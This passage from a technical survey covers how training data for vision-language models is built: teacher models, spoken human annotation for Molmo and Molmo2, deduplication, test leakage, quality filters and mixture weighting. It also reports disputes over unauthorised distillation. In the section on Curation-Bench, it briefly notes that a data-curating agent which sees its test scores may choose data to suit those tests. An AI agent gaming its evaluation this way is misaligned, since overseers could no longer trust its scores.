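They measured the effect with MM-IFEval, which has 300 items on constraints and 100 on image perception. Each row of the table shows results for the same student model fine-tuned on a different version of the data.

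| Training data | Constraints | Perception | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 55.0 | 60.8 |
| Generated in one pass | 64.9 | 46.0 | 60.2 |
| With repairs | 65.6 | 48.0 | 61.2 |
| With repairs and memory of earlier rounds | 67.1 | 51.0 | 63.1 |
| Full system | 67.2 | 54.0 | 63.9 |

One-pass data improved the student's handling of constraints but weakened its perception, for a net loss. MM-IFInstruct, an earlier set of 23,000 examples, also lowered perception to 46.0. VISA took its images from the same pool, so the images were not the cause. The full system kept the gain on constraints and brought perception back to within one question out of 100 of its starting point. In fine-tuning, then, the checks mostly prevented a loss of perception. Perception rose above its starting point, to 59.0, only when Zeng and colleagues used the same checks as scores for reinforcement learning.

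The judge for visual constraints is the weak spot because it is also a model. Zeng and colleagues agreed with about 95% of its decisions in a manual audit, but they don't report the sample size.

For VC-IFInstruct, the training counterpart of their VC-IFEval test, He and colleagues wanted constraints that a model could not satisfy without looking at the picture, such as describing only what the pedestrians are doing and ignoring the vehicles. They first used an automatic visual complexity score to remove pictures with too little in them. A VLM then adapted general constraints to each picture, covering things like position, counting, printed text and mood, and filtered out any that were irrelevant or contradictory. Finally, Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote the answers to 10,000 requests.

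That filter checks the constraints before the answer is written. People examined 200 finished examples and judged 84% valid, counting an example as valid if its answer met at least 83% of its constraints. That standard is fairly lenient, and some of the valid examples still broke a constraint.

Training on VC-IFInstruct nevertheless raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on VC-IFEval from 57.3 to 63.0, compared with 60.1 after training on MM-IFInstruct. The same pipeline produced both VC-IFInstruct and VC-IFEval, which gives VC-IFInstruct an advantage on that test. On MM-IFEval the gain was only 0.7 points, and scores on three general tests fell by between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the improvement looks real but narrow. He and colleagues also turned the examples into preference pairs, partly by editing the images, and training on those pairs worked better than fine-tuning on the answers alone.

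### Choosing the teacher

The obvious choice for writing the examples is the strongest model available. Liu and colleagues found GPT-4's examples consistently better than ChatGPT's, especially for spatial reasoning. Kasoura, Damianos and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Mining From Images*, instead used a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to write both questions and answers about pictures. Without firm prompts, it kept reverting to captions and descriptions. The 10,000 examples that passed a quality filter contain relatively few diagrams and mathematical pictures, perhaps because the model wrote worse questions about complex images. Kasoura and colleagues say that the model's size limited the quality and diversity of their data, though they did not test a larger one.

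The choice of images matters as well as the strength of the model that captions them. When Deitke and colleagues pretrained Molmo on 158,000 images with captions from ShareGPT4V and a related GPT-4o collection, it averaged 74.9 across eleven tests. With GPT-4o captions for their own larger and more varied set of images, it averaged 77.5, slightly above the 76.9 they got with human captions. The two sets also differ in size, but Molmo still averaged 76.3 with human captions for only 178,000 of their own images.

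Developers often divide the work between models to save money. Chen and colleagues paid for GPT-4V only until they could train a model to imitate it, and Deitke and colleagues used an expensive model for code and a cheap one for questions. At about 20 seconds per accepted example, one copy of VISA's teacher can produce the whole dataset in less than four days. A laboratory with its own chips can afford that, and a teacher with downloadable weights has no charge per answer.

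A teacher may also help more if it is similar to the student, for example a larger model from the same family, because its wording is closer to the student's own. The evidence for this is thin. Training on VC-IFInstruct, whose answers came from a Qwen model, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on VC-IFEval by 5.7 points and a LLaVA model's by 3.2. But the LLaVA model improved on three of four general tests, while the Qwen model got worse on three of the same four. The students also differed in strength, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing a family with the teacher. A similar teacher may also share the student's blind spots.

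### Permission to train on the answers

Developers also need permission to train on the stronger model's outputs. Commercial providers' terms typically forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, and the licences of open-weight models may set their own conditions. Terms differ between companies and change over time, so a team should read the current ones before it generates any data and keep a copy with the dataset.

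In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities to improve their own models. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic called distillation itself "a widely used and legitimate training method" and noted that companies routinely distil their own models, but it objected to competitors distilling its models without permission. It also argued that the resulting models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

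*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Anthropic made a larger accusation in June against operators linked to Alibaba, whose Qwen models serve as teachers in several of the projects above. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in China's state-run *Global Times*, quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

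In an advisory on 8 September, US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, Anthropic has separately accused seven laboratories, but none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. Anthropic's counts also call for caution, because Anthropic is a party to the dispute and the number of answers someone collected doesn't show how much a model learned from them.

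Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result.

Enforcement is hardest when the outputs have passed to someone else. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, writes that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but that purchases of other people's conversations are much harder to catch. Public datasets raise a milder version of this problem. The answers in VC-IFInstruct come from an open-weight Qwen model, but some of its material comes from LLaVA's GPT-4 data and from ALLaVA, which was written partly with GPT-4V. A team that reuses VC-IFInstruct should therefore check the origin of both the requests and the answers.

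## Collecting training examples from people

A team can avoid the licence terms and mistakes of a stronger model by asking people to write its examples. Researchers did this long before LLaVA, but mostly for short texts. COCO's captions average 11 words, which leaves room for little more than "a green train standing at a platform".

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, reports that people who write image descriptions often mention a few obvious things and leave out the detail. Setting a minimum word count doesn't solve this, because they then either take so long to type that the work becomes too expensive or paste in an answer from a commercial VLM. If they paste, the team ends up with the stronger model's text in its data after all, without knowing which examples contain it.

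### Speaking instead of typing

Ai2's solution was to have people describe images aloud. Deitke and colleagues used this method to collect PixMo-Cap, the captions on which they pretrained Molmo in 2024. They gathered web images on about 70 topics, including street signs, memes, food and blurry photographs. An annotator spoke about each image for at least 60 seconds, guided by seven questions about details such as the number of objects, their positions, any visible text and the background. Software transcribed the speech, and a text-only language model removed hesitations and tidied the style.

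At first three people described each image aloud, and the language model merged their transcripts. Later a single person spoke for at least 90 seconds, which was more efficient and, according to Deitke and colleagues, no worse. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, 90 seconds of speech gives about 225 words, which would take more than five minutes to type at 40 words a minute. The recording also shows that the annotator didn't paste the description from a VLM.

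PixMo-Cap covers 712,000 images with 1.3 million transcripts, and its captions average 196 words. Localized Narratives, an earlier dataset of spoken descriptions, averages only 37 words, so asking people to speak isn't enough to produce long captions. PixMo-Cap's minimum speaking time and seven questions probably explain much of the difference.

Tidying the transcripts made little difference to test scores. Molmo averaged 76.4 on its eleven tests after pretraining on raw transcripts, 76.5 with tidied captions and 76.9 with both. Tidying did improve the captions Molmo wrote, raising their score for accuracy and completeness from 45.2 to 53.0. More images also helped, but with diminishing returns. Leaving out PixMo-Cap lowered the average test score to 74.9, but a quarter of its images recovered most of the loss.

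### Questions, answers and points

For PixMo-AskModelAnything, annotators asked questions about images and a text-only model drafted the answers. Suppose an annotator picks a photograph of a bakery's price board and asks which loaf is cheapest. A text-recognition program extracts the text on the board, a captioning model trained on PixMo-Cap describes the scene, and the text-only model drafts an answer from these two texts. If the answer is the rye loaf but a sticker on the board covers that price, the annotator rejects the draft, explains the problem and asks for another, until the answer is satisfactory. Deitke and colleagues collected 162,000 question-answer pairs about 73,000 images in this way.

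The annotator has to check the answer against the picture but doesn't have to write it. Nobody made this check in LLaVA's pipeline.

Removing AskModelAnything from fine-tuning lowered Molmo's test average by only 0.1 points. But people preferred the resulting model to the standard one in only 40% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. Most of the eleven tests require a short answer or a choice among options, so they can easily miss an improvement in how a model answers ordinary requests.

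The third collection, PixMo-Points, teaches a model to show where things are. An annotator clicks on something in an image, describes it and then clicks on every other instance of it. This is much faster than drawing boxes or outlines, and it produced 2.3 million question-point pairs on 223,000 images. Molmo learns to write the points as text, with coordinates from 0 to 100 across and down the image. When asked to count the penguins in a photograph, it writes a numbered point for each one, and the last number is the count.

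Deitke and colleagues built a counting test called PixMo-Count and found that having the model point to the objects before counting them raised accuracy from 80.2% to 86.3%. When they trained a model with the right number of points but in random places, accuracy was 76.3%. The gain therefore comes from locating the objects and not just from writing a longer answer.

In about 359,000 cases, the object isn't in the image and the correct response is to say so. Training questions that only mention visible things would reinforce the early models' habit of answering "yes".

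### How Molmo compared

The largest Molmo model, with 72 billion weights, did well against the proprietary models of 2024. The table's averages without PixMo-Count are calculated from the individual test scores. MMMU is the test of expert knowledge described earlier.

| Model | Eleven tests | Without PixMo-Count | MMMU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-72B | 81.2 | 80.8 | 54.1 | 1077 |
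| Qwen2-VL-72B | 79.4 | 81.8 | 64.5 | 1037 |
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | 80.4 | 69.1 | 1079 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.3 | 79.7 | 62.2 | 1074 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.7 | 78.6 | 68.3 | 1069 |

Molmo ranks first on the tests only when PixMo-Count is included. Without it, Molmo's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 2.7 points to less than half a point, and Qwen2-VL, which has open weights but closed data, scores higher than Molmo. Molmo was also well behind on MMMU, and Deitke and colleagues think this is because its training data contained too little advanced reasoning.

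The Molmo researchers collected about 15,000 image-and-question pairs for human evaluation, in ten categories including counting, charts, homework and captions. About 870 people compared answers from two unnamed models at a time and chose the better one or called a tie. The researchers used more than 325,000 of these judgements to calculate Elo ratings for 27 models. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of about 64%, so Molmo-72B and GPT-4o, two points apart, were almost equal.

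However, the questions came from the same workforce that produced the training data, and they included many of the counting and description tasks that Molmo does best. Results from November 2024 were less favorable to Molmo on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models on their own questions. Molmo-72B was the highest-rated open model there, with a rating of 1115, but the same version of GPT-4o had 1213.

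Even so, Molmo shows that developers could build a competitive VLM in 2024 without having another company's VLM write any of the training data. It doesn't show that people write better captions than such a VLM. Training on GPT-4o's captions for the same images gave a slightly higher test average than training on the human ones, and people preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's captions in 55% of the comparisons without a tie. The preference test had only 500 questions and probably many ties, so 55% is too close to even to show which captions are better.

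It is also unclear how far Molmo could have got with human work alone. Text-only models tidied the captions, drafted the answers and wrote the code for PixMo's charts and documents. Because these models didn't process images, they couldn't pass on visual errors of their own, but Molmo could still have learned their phrasing and their assumptions about what a scene usually contains. GPT-4o also influenced Molmo indirectly, because Deitke and colleagues based most design decisions on a caption score that GPT-4o calculated from text.

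### From photographs to video

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same methods to video. Annotators watched silent clips of 10 to 30 seconds, described each one aloud, corrected the transcript and then described the whole video. A text-only model combined their descriptions with captions the original Molmo generated for single frames. The dataset has captions for 104,000 videos and 431,000 clips. The captions average 924 words per video, compared with 547 in LLaVA-Video-178K, an earlier set written with a commercial model.

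Much of that length comes from Molmo's frame captions. A model trained on the human descriptions alone covered 13% of the details that people mentioned when describing a set of test videos. Adding the frame captions raised this to 25%, but the share of the model's statements that matched people's descriptions fell from 67% to 60%.

People supplied three other kinds of video data:

- They wrote questions for 140,000 question-answer pairs and corrected answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drafted from a caption.
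- They answered more than 650,000 pointing requests about 280,000 videos by finding the right frame and clicking on each object. A language model had written the requests.
- They wrote 15,000 descriptions of objects that earlier datasets had already traced through 3,600 clips, as material for learning to follow objects over time.

Clark and colleagues compared the 8-billion-weight Molmo2 with a Qwen3-VL model of the same size and with proprietary models available in late 2025. The last column shows the best proprietary score in each row.

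| Test | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Best proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 video tests | 63.1 | 59.5 | 71.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Counting in video | 35.5 | 29.6 | 37.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Pointing in video | 38.4 | 1.5 | 20.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Tracking in video | 56.2 | 28.7 | 47.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Average of 11 image tests | 81.7 | 81.2 | 86.2 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| MMMU | 53.0 | 69.6 | 85.2 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
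| Human rating | 1057 | 1054 | 1096 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Molmo2's big wins are on pointing and tracking, the skills for which people supplied special data. Clark and colleagues built the counting, pointing and tracking tests in the table with much the same methods as the training data, which gave Molmo2 an advantage. Qwen3-VL's score of 1.5 on pointing may also be partly due to trouble with the output format, although Clark and colleagues tried several prompts and formats for the other models.

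A smaller experiment measured how much the human clicks add to older data. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on points converted from existing tracking datasets got 9.0% right on the new counting test, which asks about many kinds of objects and events. Adding the human clicks raised this to 34.5%. They made almost no difference on BURST-VideoCount, a test derived from one of the older datasets, where the two versions scored 61.6% and 61.5%.

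In human ratings based on more than 105,000 judgements, Molmo2 was level with Qwen3-VL and ahead of GPT-5, which scored 1031. On captions alone, people preferred Qwen3-VL, partly because Molmo2 sometimes ended a very long description with repetition or nonsense. Captions of nearly a thousand words may have contributed to this.

Ai2's announcement, *Molmo 2* (2025), stresses that its models trained on 9.19 million videos, compared with 72.5 million for Meta's PerceptionLM. Molmo2-8B beats the 8-billion-parameter PerceptionLM by about seven points in average video score. Careful data collection may well explain part of the gap, but the two also use different language models.

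### Reusing older question sets

Existing datasets can also supply human data. Deitke and colleagues trained Molmo on 440,000 question-answer pairs about 83,000 images from VQA v2.0, a set of questions and short answers that people wrote about COCO photographs. That is almost three times as many pairs as in AskModelAnything, and the team did not have to pay anyone to write them. Where people had answered a question differently, the team kept the most common answer.

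Deitke and colleagues drew about 30% of Molmo's fine-tuning examples from 16 academic datasets, some of them partly or wholly made by programs. ChartQA, one of the mixed sets, has 21,000 synthetic questions about charts and 7,000 written by people. The synthetic questions looked noisier, so the researchers gave the two groups equal total weight.

Fine-tuning on older datasets alone produces a poor assistant. A version of Molmo fine-tuned only on academic data averaged 72.5 on the eleven tests but won just 17% of its comparisons with the standard model, excluding ties. An answer such as "2" or "yes" earns full marks on VQA v2.0 but is not much use in a conversation. Deitke and colleagues added tags to these questions so that Molmo would use the terse style only for tests.

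Reuse also makes test results harder to compare. Molmo-72B scored 86.5 on VQA v2.0's test questions and GPT-4o scored 78.7, but Molmo had been trained on that dataset's training questions. Older datasets also come with their own terms of use, and Ai2 warns that some of those used to train Molmo2 allow only academic and non-commercial use.

### People and models compared

Cost is the clearest difference, though neither Molmo paper gives a price. PixMo-Cap has 1.3 million transcripts of a minute or more each, which amounts to at least 21,000 hours of speech, or nearly two minutes per image. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, the speaking time alone would cost about $325,000. The ShareGPT4V project's captioning model took about three seconds per image on one chip, not counting the cost of the GPT-4V captions it was trained on.

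However, models are only cheap if the developer can run them. *GPIC* (2026), which describes a large collection of captioned images for training image generators, calls closed VLMs "prohibitively expensive" for captioning the full collection. The developers used open Qwen3-VL models instead.

The following accuracy figures can't be used to rank people against models, because they come from different tasks and were judged by different standards. Shiono and colleagues checked 100 question-answer pairs that GPT-4 and GPT-4V had written about images, and found that more than 80% were correct in every respect. *CaTS-Bench* (2025) found that 98.6% of about 2,900 model-written captions were factually correct, but these described series of numbers, which are easier to get right than a crowded street. When a second group of annotators checked the object descriptions that people had written for Molmo2's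 tracking data, only about 70% passed.

Evidence is mixed on the common claim that model-written text is monotonous. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) compared users' own video captions with captions from a model trained on Facebook and Instagram videos. The model's captions made it easier to find the right video for a piece of text but lowered accuracy at classifying videos. The paper suggests repetitive phrasing as a possible cause, but found it in only about 3% of the captions, which seems rather small to explain the drop. It reports that rewriting the captions with a small language model removed the repetition. *CaTS-Bench* found near-duplicates in only 2.3% of cases, and its 35 participants could not reliably tell model-written captions from versions that people had rewritten.

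People can't produce as many examples as language models can. Molmo2's data include 140,000 video question-answer pairs that people helped to write and 1.3 million that a language model wrote from captions and transcripts. *GPIC* used people for a much smaller job, correcting captions for 1,520 images. Its developers scored four sizes of Qwen3-VL against the corrected captions, on points such as counting, positions and printed text, to help them choose a model to caption the rest.

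## Filtering the examples and setting the mixture

A team that has collected examples from models, people and older datasets must then combine them into one training set. The team usually converts everything to one format first, then removes duplicates and examples that match test items, scores the rest, drops or repairs the weak ones, and finally decides how often each kind should appear in training.

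Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) built FineVision, an open dataset, by merging more than 200 public datasets into 24.3 million examples with 17.3 million images. It is a useful case because they published their scoring prompts and an experiment that failed.

### One format and fewer duplicates

Public datasets store their annotations in very different forms, such as captions, relations like "cat left of dog", or recorded clicks on a screen. Wiedmann and colleagues had Claude study each dataset and write a script that turned it into requests and answers. People reviewed every script and checked a sample of its output. "Cat left of dog" became a yes/no question with a short explanation, and a caption became the answer to a request such as "Describe this image". For the screen data, the scripts gave each action a single name and wrote positions as numbers between 0 and 1, so that a click's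 coordinates don't depend on the size of the screen.

To find duplicates, Wiedmann and colleagues used a copy-detection network that turns each image into a vector. They flagged pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. No single threshold suits every kind of picture. Two charts drawn from the same template can score above 0.95 even though their numbers differ, while matching hand drawings can score just below it. The team therefore inspected overlapping datasets by hand before merging them.

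Other developers define a duplicate differently. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2025) built Honey-Data-15M, a dataset from Tsinghua University and Tencent described in *Bee*. They removed an example only if both its image and its request matched another example's, so two different questions about the same photograph both stay in. For captioned web images, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes rewriting the captions and then comparing only the new text, to preserve visual variety. The Qwen3-VL developers also grouped the images by content to find subjects with few examples, and added more examples of those subjects.

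### Matches with the tests

To look for leakage, Wiedmann and colleagues used the same method to compare FineVision's images with those in 66 public tests. About 1% of FineVision's images, or roughly 176,000, matched a test image. In three older collections, the share was between 2% and 3%.

They then removed the matches from each collection and trained new models. The average score on eleven tests fell by 1.6 points for FineVision and by 2.7 to 3.7 points for the others, so FineVision's lead grew. Some of the drop may come from losing useful examples, such as charts that share a template with a test item but have different numbers. The check covers only images, so it can't find test questions copied into a text-only dataset.

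The published version of FineVision still contains the flagged images, because Wiedmann and colleagues don't consider a match to be proof of leakage. A team that downloads it has to remove them itself. This is fairly easy for the 66 tests, because the researchers released their matching program and the vectors for the test images, but the team has to handle any newer test itself.

### Ratings that did not work as a filter

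Two models from Alibaba rated every question and answer in FineVision from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- **Formatting:** is the text clean and readable?
- **Relevance:** does the answer respond to the question?
- **Visual dependency:** does the question need the image?
- **Image-question correspondence:** does the image contain what the question asks about?

Wiedmann and colleagues then trained models on only the highly rated examples, trying different thresholds for each quality and for all four together. Filtering generally gave no improvement over the full dataset, which beat every filter that required high ratings on all four qualities.

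The prompts suggest that one reason is that none of the four ratings compares the answer with the image. A text-only model rated formatting and relevance, so those ratings used the answer but not the image. The prompts for the other two qualities include the question but not the answer. An example whose answer wrongly places strawberry yogurt in the refrigerator could score 5 on all four.

Some of the ratings also give little basis for filtering, since about 97% of the answers scored 4 or 5 for formatting and more than 85% did for relevance. The ratings that do vary differ by subject. Mathematics scored lower on all four qualities, and plain text transcription scored lower on formatting and relevance. A strict threshold therefore removes a larger share of these subjects, which changes the mixture of subjects as well as the quality of the answers. This could easily lower test scores, since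 five of the eleven tests involve charts, documents or other printed text. A team could separate the two effects by filtering within each subject and keeping every subject's share the same.

Wiedmann and colleagues conclude only that these particular ratings are poor filters. They cite other projects that gained from selecting examples by difficulty or by how well the image and text match. Their model had only 460 million weights, and a larger one might respond differently.

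### Repairing answers

Zhang and colleagues repaired many examples that a stricter filter would have dropped. They started with about 24 million examples from public datasets, including LLaVA's successors and PixMo. They used rules to remove tiny images and requests with repeated text, and used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to remove requests that didn't fit their image, such as "solve the function problem" next to a picture of oranges.

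Zhang and colleagues next used Qwen2.5-VL to replace short answers with worked solutions. For a chart question with the answer "12", the model might read 31 and 19 from two bars and subtract. Qwen2.5-VL-72B then compared the solution's conclusion with the original answer. If the two matched, the solution went into the dataset. If they did not, a stronger commercial model wrote a longer solution, and the researchers discarded the example if that also failed the check. They did not rewrite answers for tasks such as text recognition, which require little reasoning.

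Honey-Data-15M contains 12.1 million examples with short reasoning and 2.9 million with long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report that every stage of the process improved results, and that their 8-billion-parameter model, Bee-8B, is competitive with InternVL3.5-8B, whose training data are not public.

The check works well when the original answer is right. If the original answer is wrong, a correct new answer fails the check, which probably removes the example. But if the rewriting model makes the same mistake, the error stays in the data with an explanation attached. The check still catches many errors that FineVision's ratings could not, because the rewriting model looks at the image and has to reach the same answer independently.

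The instruction set for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, another open model from 2025, has 22 million examples, about as many as FineVision and about 50% more than Honey-Data-15M. These counts are hard to compare because examples can range from a single word about a chart to a page of reasoning.

Qwen3-VL's developers filter the requests and answers in their fine-tuning data separately. They drop requests whose answers are hard to verify and reword ambiguous ones. They then use rules to filter out answers that repeat themselves or are cut off, and a model to judge the rest on qualities such as correctness and use of the image.

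They also drop mathematics problems with pictures if a text-only model can solve them without the picture. For example, a drawing of a right triangle might come with the question "The short sides are 3 cm and 4 cm. How long is the third side?" A text-only model will answer 5 cm, so they would drop this problem, but they would keep it if the two lengths appeared only in the drawing. This applies the control run without images to training data. It directly tests whether a problem needs its picture, which FineVision's visual dependency rating only estimates. However, a lucky guess can remove a good problem, and with four answer options, random guessing would remove a quarter of the good problems.

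### How often to use each dataset

The simplest mixture draws every example equally often, so each dataset's share is proportional to its size and large datasets dominate. A common alternative, which Dai and colleagues used for InstructBLIP, makes the share proportional to the square root of the size. With three datasets of 1,000,000, 90,000 and 10,000 examples, this reduces the largest dataset's share of the draws from about 91% to about 71%.

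| Examples in dataset | Proportional | Square root | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 91% | 71% | 33% |
| 90,000 | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 7% | 33% |

Giving small datasets a larger share of the mixture means repeating their examples. In a run of 1.1 million draws, proportional sampling uses each example about once. Square-root sampling uses each example in the smallest dataset about 8 times and leaves out at least a fifth of the largest dataset. With equal shares, the smallest dataset repeats about 37 times, enough for the model to start memorising its answers.

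A dataset's share also depends on whether the team counts examples, question-answer turns or answer tokens. In FineVision, the chart dataset PlotQA supplies 0.6% of the examples but 23% of the turns, because it has well over a hundred questions per chart. Its answers are so short that they make up only about 1% of the answer tokens. The object-detection dataset Objects365 supplies 7% of the examples but 23% of the answer tokens. A team that balances its mixture by examples could therefore end up with a very different balance by tokens.

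Qwen3-VL's developers deal with this by applying a square root to the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) rather than to the sampling. A 1,000-token answer has 100 times as much influence as a 10-token answer if every token counts equally, the same influence if every example counts equally, and about 10 times as much with the square root. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, this improved multimodal performance without harming text ability, which matters because the mixture also includes text-only data.

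### Searching for a better mixture

Square-root sampling does not account for the quality or difficulty of the data, so developers usually adjust the shares by hand. *MaD-Mix* (2026) instead calculates the shares from a score for each kind of data. The score measures how well the model's internal representations of that data align across images and text. The resulting mixture matched the performance of hand-tuned ones with 22% fewer training steps.

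In *DecoupleMix*, Xie, Guo and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) split the problem in two. They first set the share of each broad category, such as document reading or video, by training small trial runs. They try several shares for one category, scaling the others to fit, then keep the share that scores best and move on to the next category. With five categories and four candidate shares each, one round takes 20 runs, while trying every combination would take 1,024. This shortcut can miss a good combination that requires changing two shares together.

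Within a category, they rate whole datasets. A model scores 150 examples from each one for quality and difficulty, and the scores agree fairly well with people's. If sᵢ is the combined score of dataset i and wᵢ its share of the category, they choose the shares that maximise

Σ wᵢ·sᵢ − γ·Σ wᵢ·log wᵢ

The first part favours datasets with high scores. The second is largest when all shares are equal, so it keeps one dataset from taking over, and γ sets how strongly. Without further limits, the solution is

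wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/γ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/γ)

For datasets scoring 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, γ = 0.5 gives shares of 51%, 34% and 15%. With γ = 0.1, the highest-scoring dataset gets 88% and the lowest-scoring gets almost nothing. Xie and colleagues also set upper and lower limits on the shares, partly because a small dataset can run out of tokens.

They compared this with stacking, in which developers pool every dataset that passes a quality filter and sample in proportion to size. These are average scores on 16 tests for a model with 4 billion weights:

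| Training tokens | Stacking | DecoupleMix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 56.6 | 58.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 billion | 58.2 | 60.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 billion | 59.7 | 61.1 | 1.4 |

The searched mixture did as well with 2.5 billion tokens as stacking did with 5 billion. When stacking used Bee's category shares but was otherwise unchanged, it scored 56.1 with 2.5 billion tokens, slightly below plain stacking. A mixture that suits one collection of datasets may not suit another.

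A longer run on 80 billion tokens matched Qwen3-VL-4B's average of 62.5. This is weaker evidence for the mixture because Xie and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL's own vision encoder, so their model already benefited from Alibaba's training.

Their method can also help decide whether a new dataset is worth adding. They hold the category shares and total budget fixed, so the new dataset displaces only data from its own category. When they added one text-recognition dataset this way, scores in that category rose by 0.3 points and the overall average by 0.2. Adding it without these limits raised text-recognition scores by 1.5 points, because the category then took up more of the training, but raised the overall average by only 0.1. The limits make the comparison fairer, but differences in the average this small could easily be due to chance.

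### Is mixing more important than filtering?

The largest test of this question so far is *DataComp-VLM*, a benchmark for training data. Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) collected 160 datasets with 6 trillion tokens, covering captions, documents that mix text and images, plain text and instruction examples. They fixed the model sizes and token budgets to compare ways of filtering and mixing the data. They conclude that mixing, not filtering, is the key to a good dataset. Mixtures with mostly instruction examples improved more with scale than mixtures with mostly captions.

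With the resulting dataset, a model with 8 billion weights trained on 200 billion tokens averaged 63.6% on 33 tasks, 5.4 points more than with FineVision. The project's page for a smaller model, mlfoundations' *dcvlm 2b model*, gives the mixture as 70% instruction examples, 15% plain text, 10% captions and 5% mixed documents. At this smaller scale, with 2 billion weights and 25 billion tokens, the lead is much narrower:

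| Tasks | FineVision | DataComp-VLM |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| Knowledge | 62.6 | 60.5 |
| Printed text and charts | 51.9 | 45.8 |
| Visual detail | 45.8 | 47.3 |
| Multilingual | 40.6 | 44.2 |
| Text only | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| All 33 | 50.6 | 51.7 |

For a small model that reads invoices, FineVision would have been the better choice.

The 5.4 points reflect more than mixing, because the two datasets also draw on different sources and FineVision is much smaller than the DataComp-VLM pool. Wiedmann and colleagues' standard run, which had room for about 84 billion tokens, already went through FineVision more than once. A run of 200 billion tokens probably repeated it several times, although the two projects count image tokens differently. Part of the growing gap may therefore come from FineVision running out of new examples. The controlled comparisons within the DataComp-VLM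 pool are better evidence for mixing.

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a study by the data-curation company DatologyAI, seems to point the other way. It compared training on 10 million single-image examples from MAmmoTH-VL, a public instruction dataset, with training on a curated version of the same set. The model, training method and number of tokens stayed the same. For a model with 2 billion weights, curation raised the average score on 20 public tests by 11.7 points.

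Much of this gain comes from four tests that ask the model to locate things in an image. Their average rose from about 31 to 65, as inferred from the study's other averages, while the other 16 tests improved by about 6 points on average. DatologyAI also compared the eleven tests that had influenced the curation, which improved by 15.4 points, with the nine that hadn't, which improved by 7.2. Without the four locating tests, the first group's gain falls to 4.8 points, less than the second group's. This is fairly good evidence that DatologyAI didn't just fit its data to the tests, though the company has an obvious interest in a large result.

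The two studies disagree less than they appear to. DatologyAI removed duplicates, filtered the data, changed the mixture and added synthetic examples, some of them made for particular skills. *20/20 Vision Language Models* measures the combined effect of these steps, so its gain could come mostly from the new examples and the mixture, with filtering adding little, which would fit DataComp-VLM's finding. The jump on the locating tests looks more like the effect of adding suitable training material than of removing bad examples.

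The baselines also differ. DatologyAI compared its data with an uncurated set in which many images and texts appear repeatedly, whereas FineVision had already been cleaned and reviewed by people when Wiedmann and colleagues tried to filter it further. Filtering helps more when the starting data are bad, and some filters do things that changing the mixture cannot, such as removing test images or mathematics problems that can be solved without their picture. A team with reasonably clean data should probably use its first trial runs to test the mixture. If it filters by a general quality score, it should check which subjects the filter removes.

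### Handing the work to an AI agent

AI agents, models that plan and carry out tasks with software, already do parts of this work. For example, Claude wrote the conversion scripts for FineVision under human review. Choosing the data is harder, because an agent can only tell whether a choice was good by training a model on it.

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) presents Curation-Bench, which tests how well agents curate training data. The agent curates a pool of public instruction examples, and the benchmark fine-tunes a VLM on the result. Each fine-tuning task starts from a fixed checkpoint of one of four models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model. Another task uses 12.8 million captioned images to train a model like CLIP. The agent can only decide which image-caption pairs to keep, because the pool, computing budget, model design and tests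 are fixed.

These restrictions let researchers credit a better score to the agent's choices, but they also leave out much of what seems to have helped most in the projects above. In the captioned-image task, for example, an agent can't rewrite a poor answer or create examples of a missing skill. An agent that sees its test scores after each attempt may start choosing data that suit those tests. A team using such an agent should keep some tests hidden from it until the end, and check whether scores on those improve too.

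## Supervised fine-tuning and its side effects

Once the mixture is ready, the training software runs through it in small batches and adjusts the model's weights after each one. The team has to decide which weights to adjust, by how much and in what order. It also has to watch for side effects, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can weaken skills the model already had.

### The loss

In SFT, the loss is the negative logarithm of the target answer's probability, which breaks down into one term per token:

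L = −log p(y₁ | v, x) − log p(y₂ | v, x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | v, x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

An answer token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Most of the adjustment therefore comes from tokens with a low probability.

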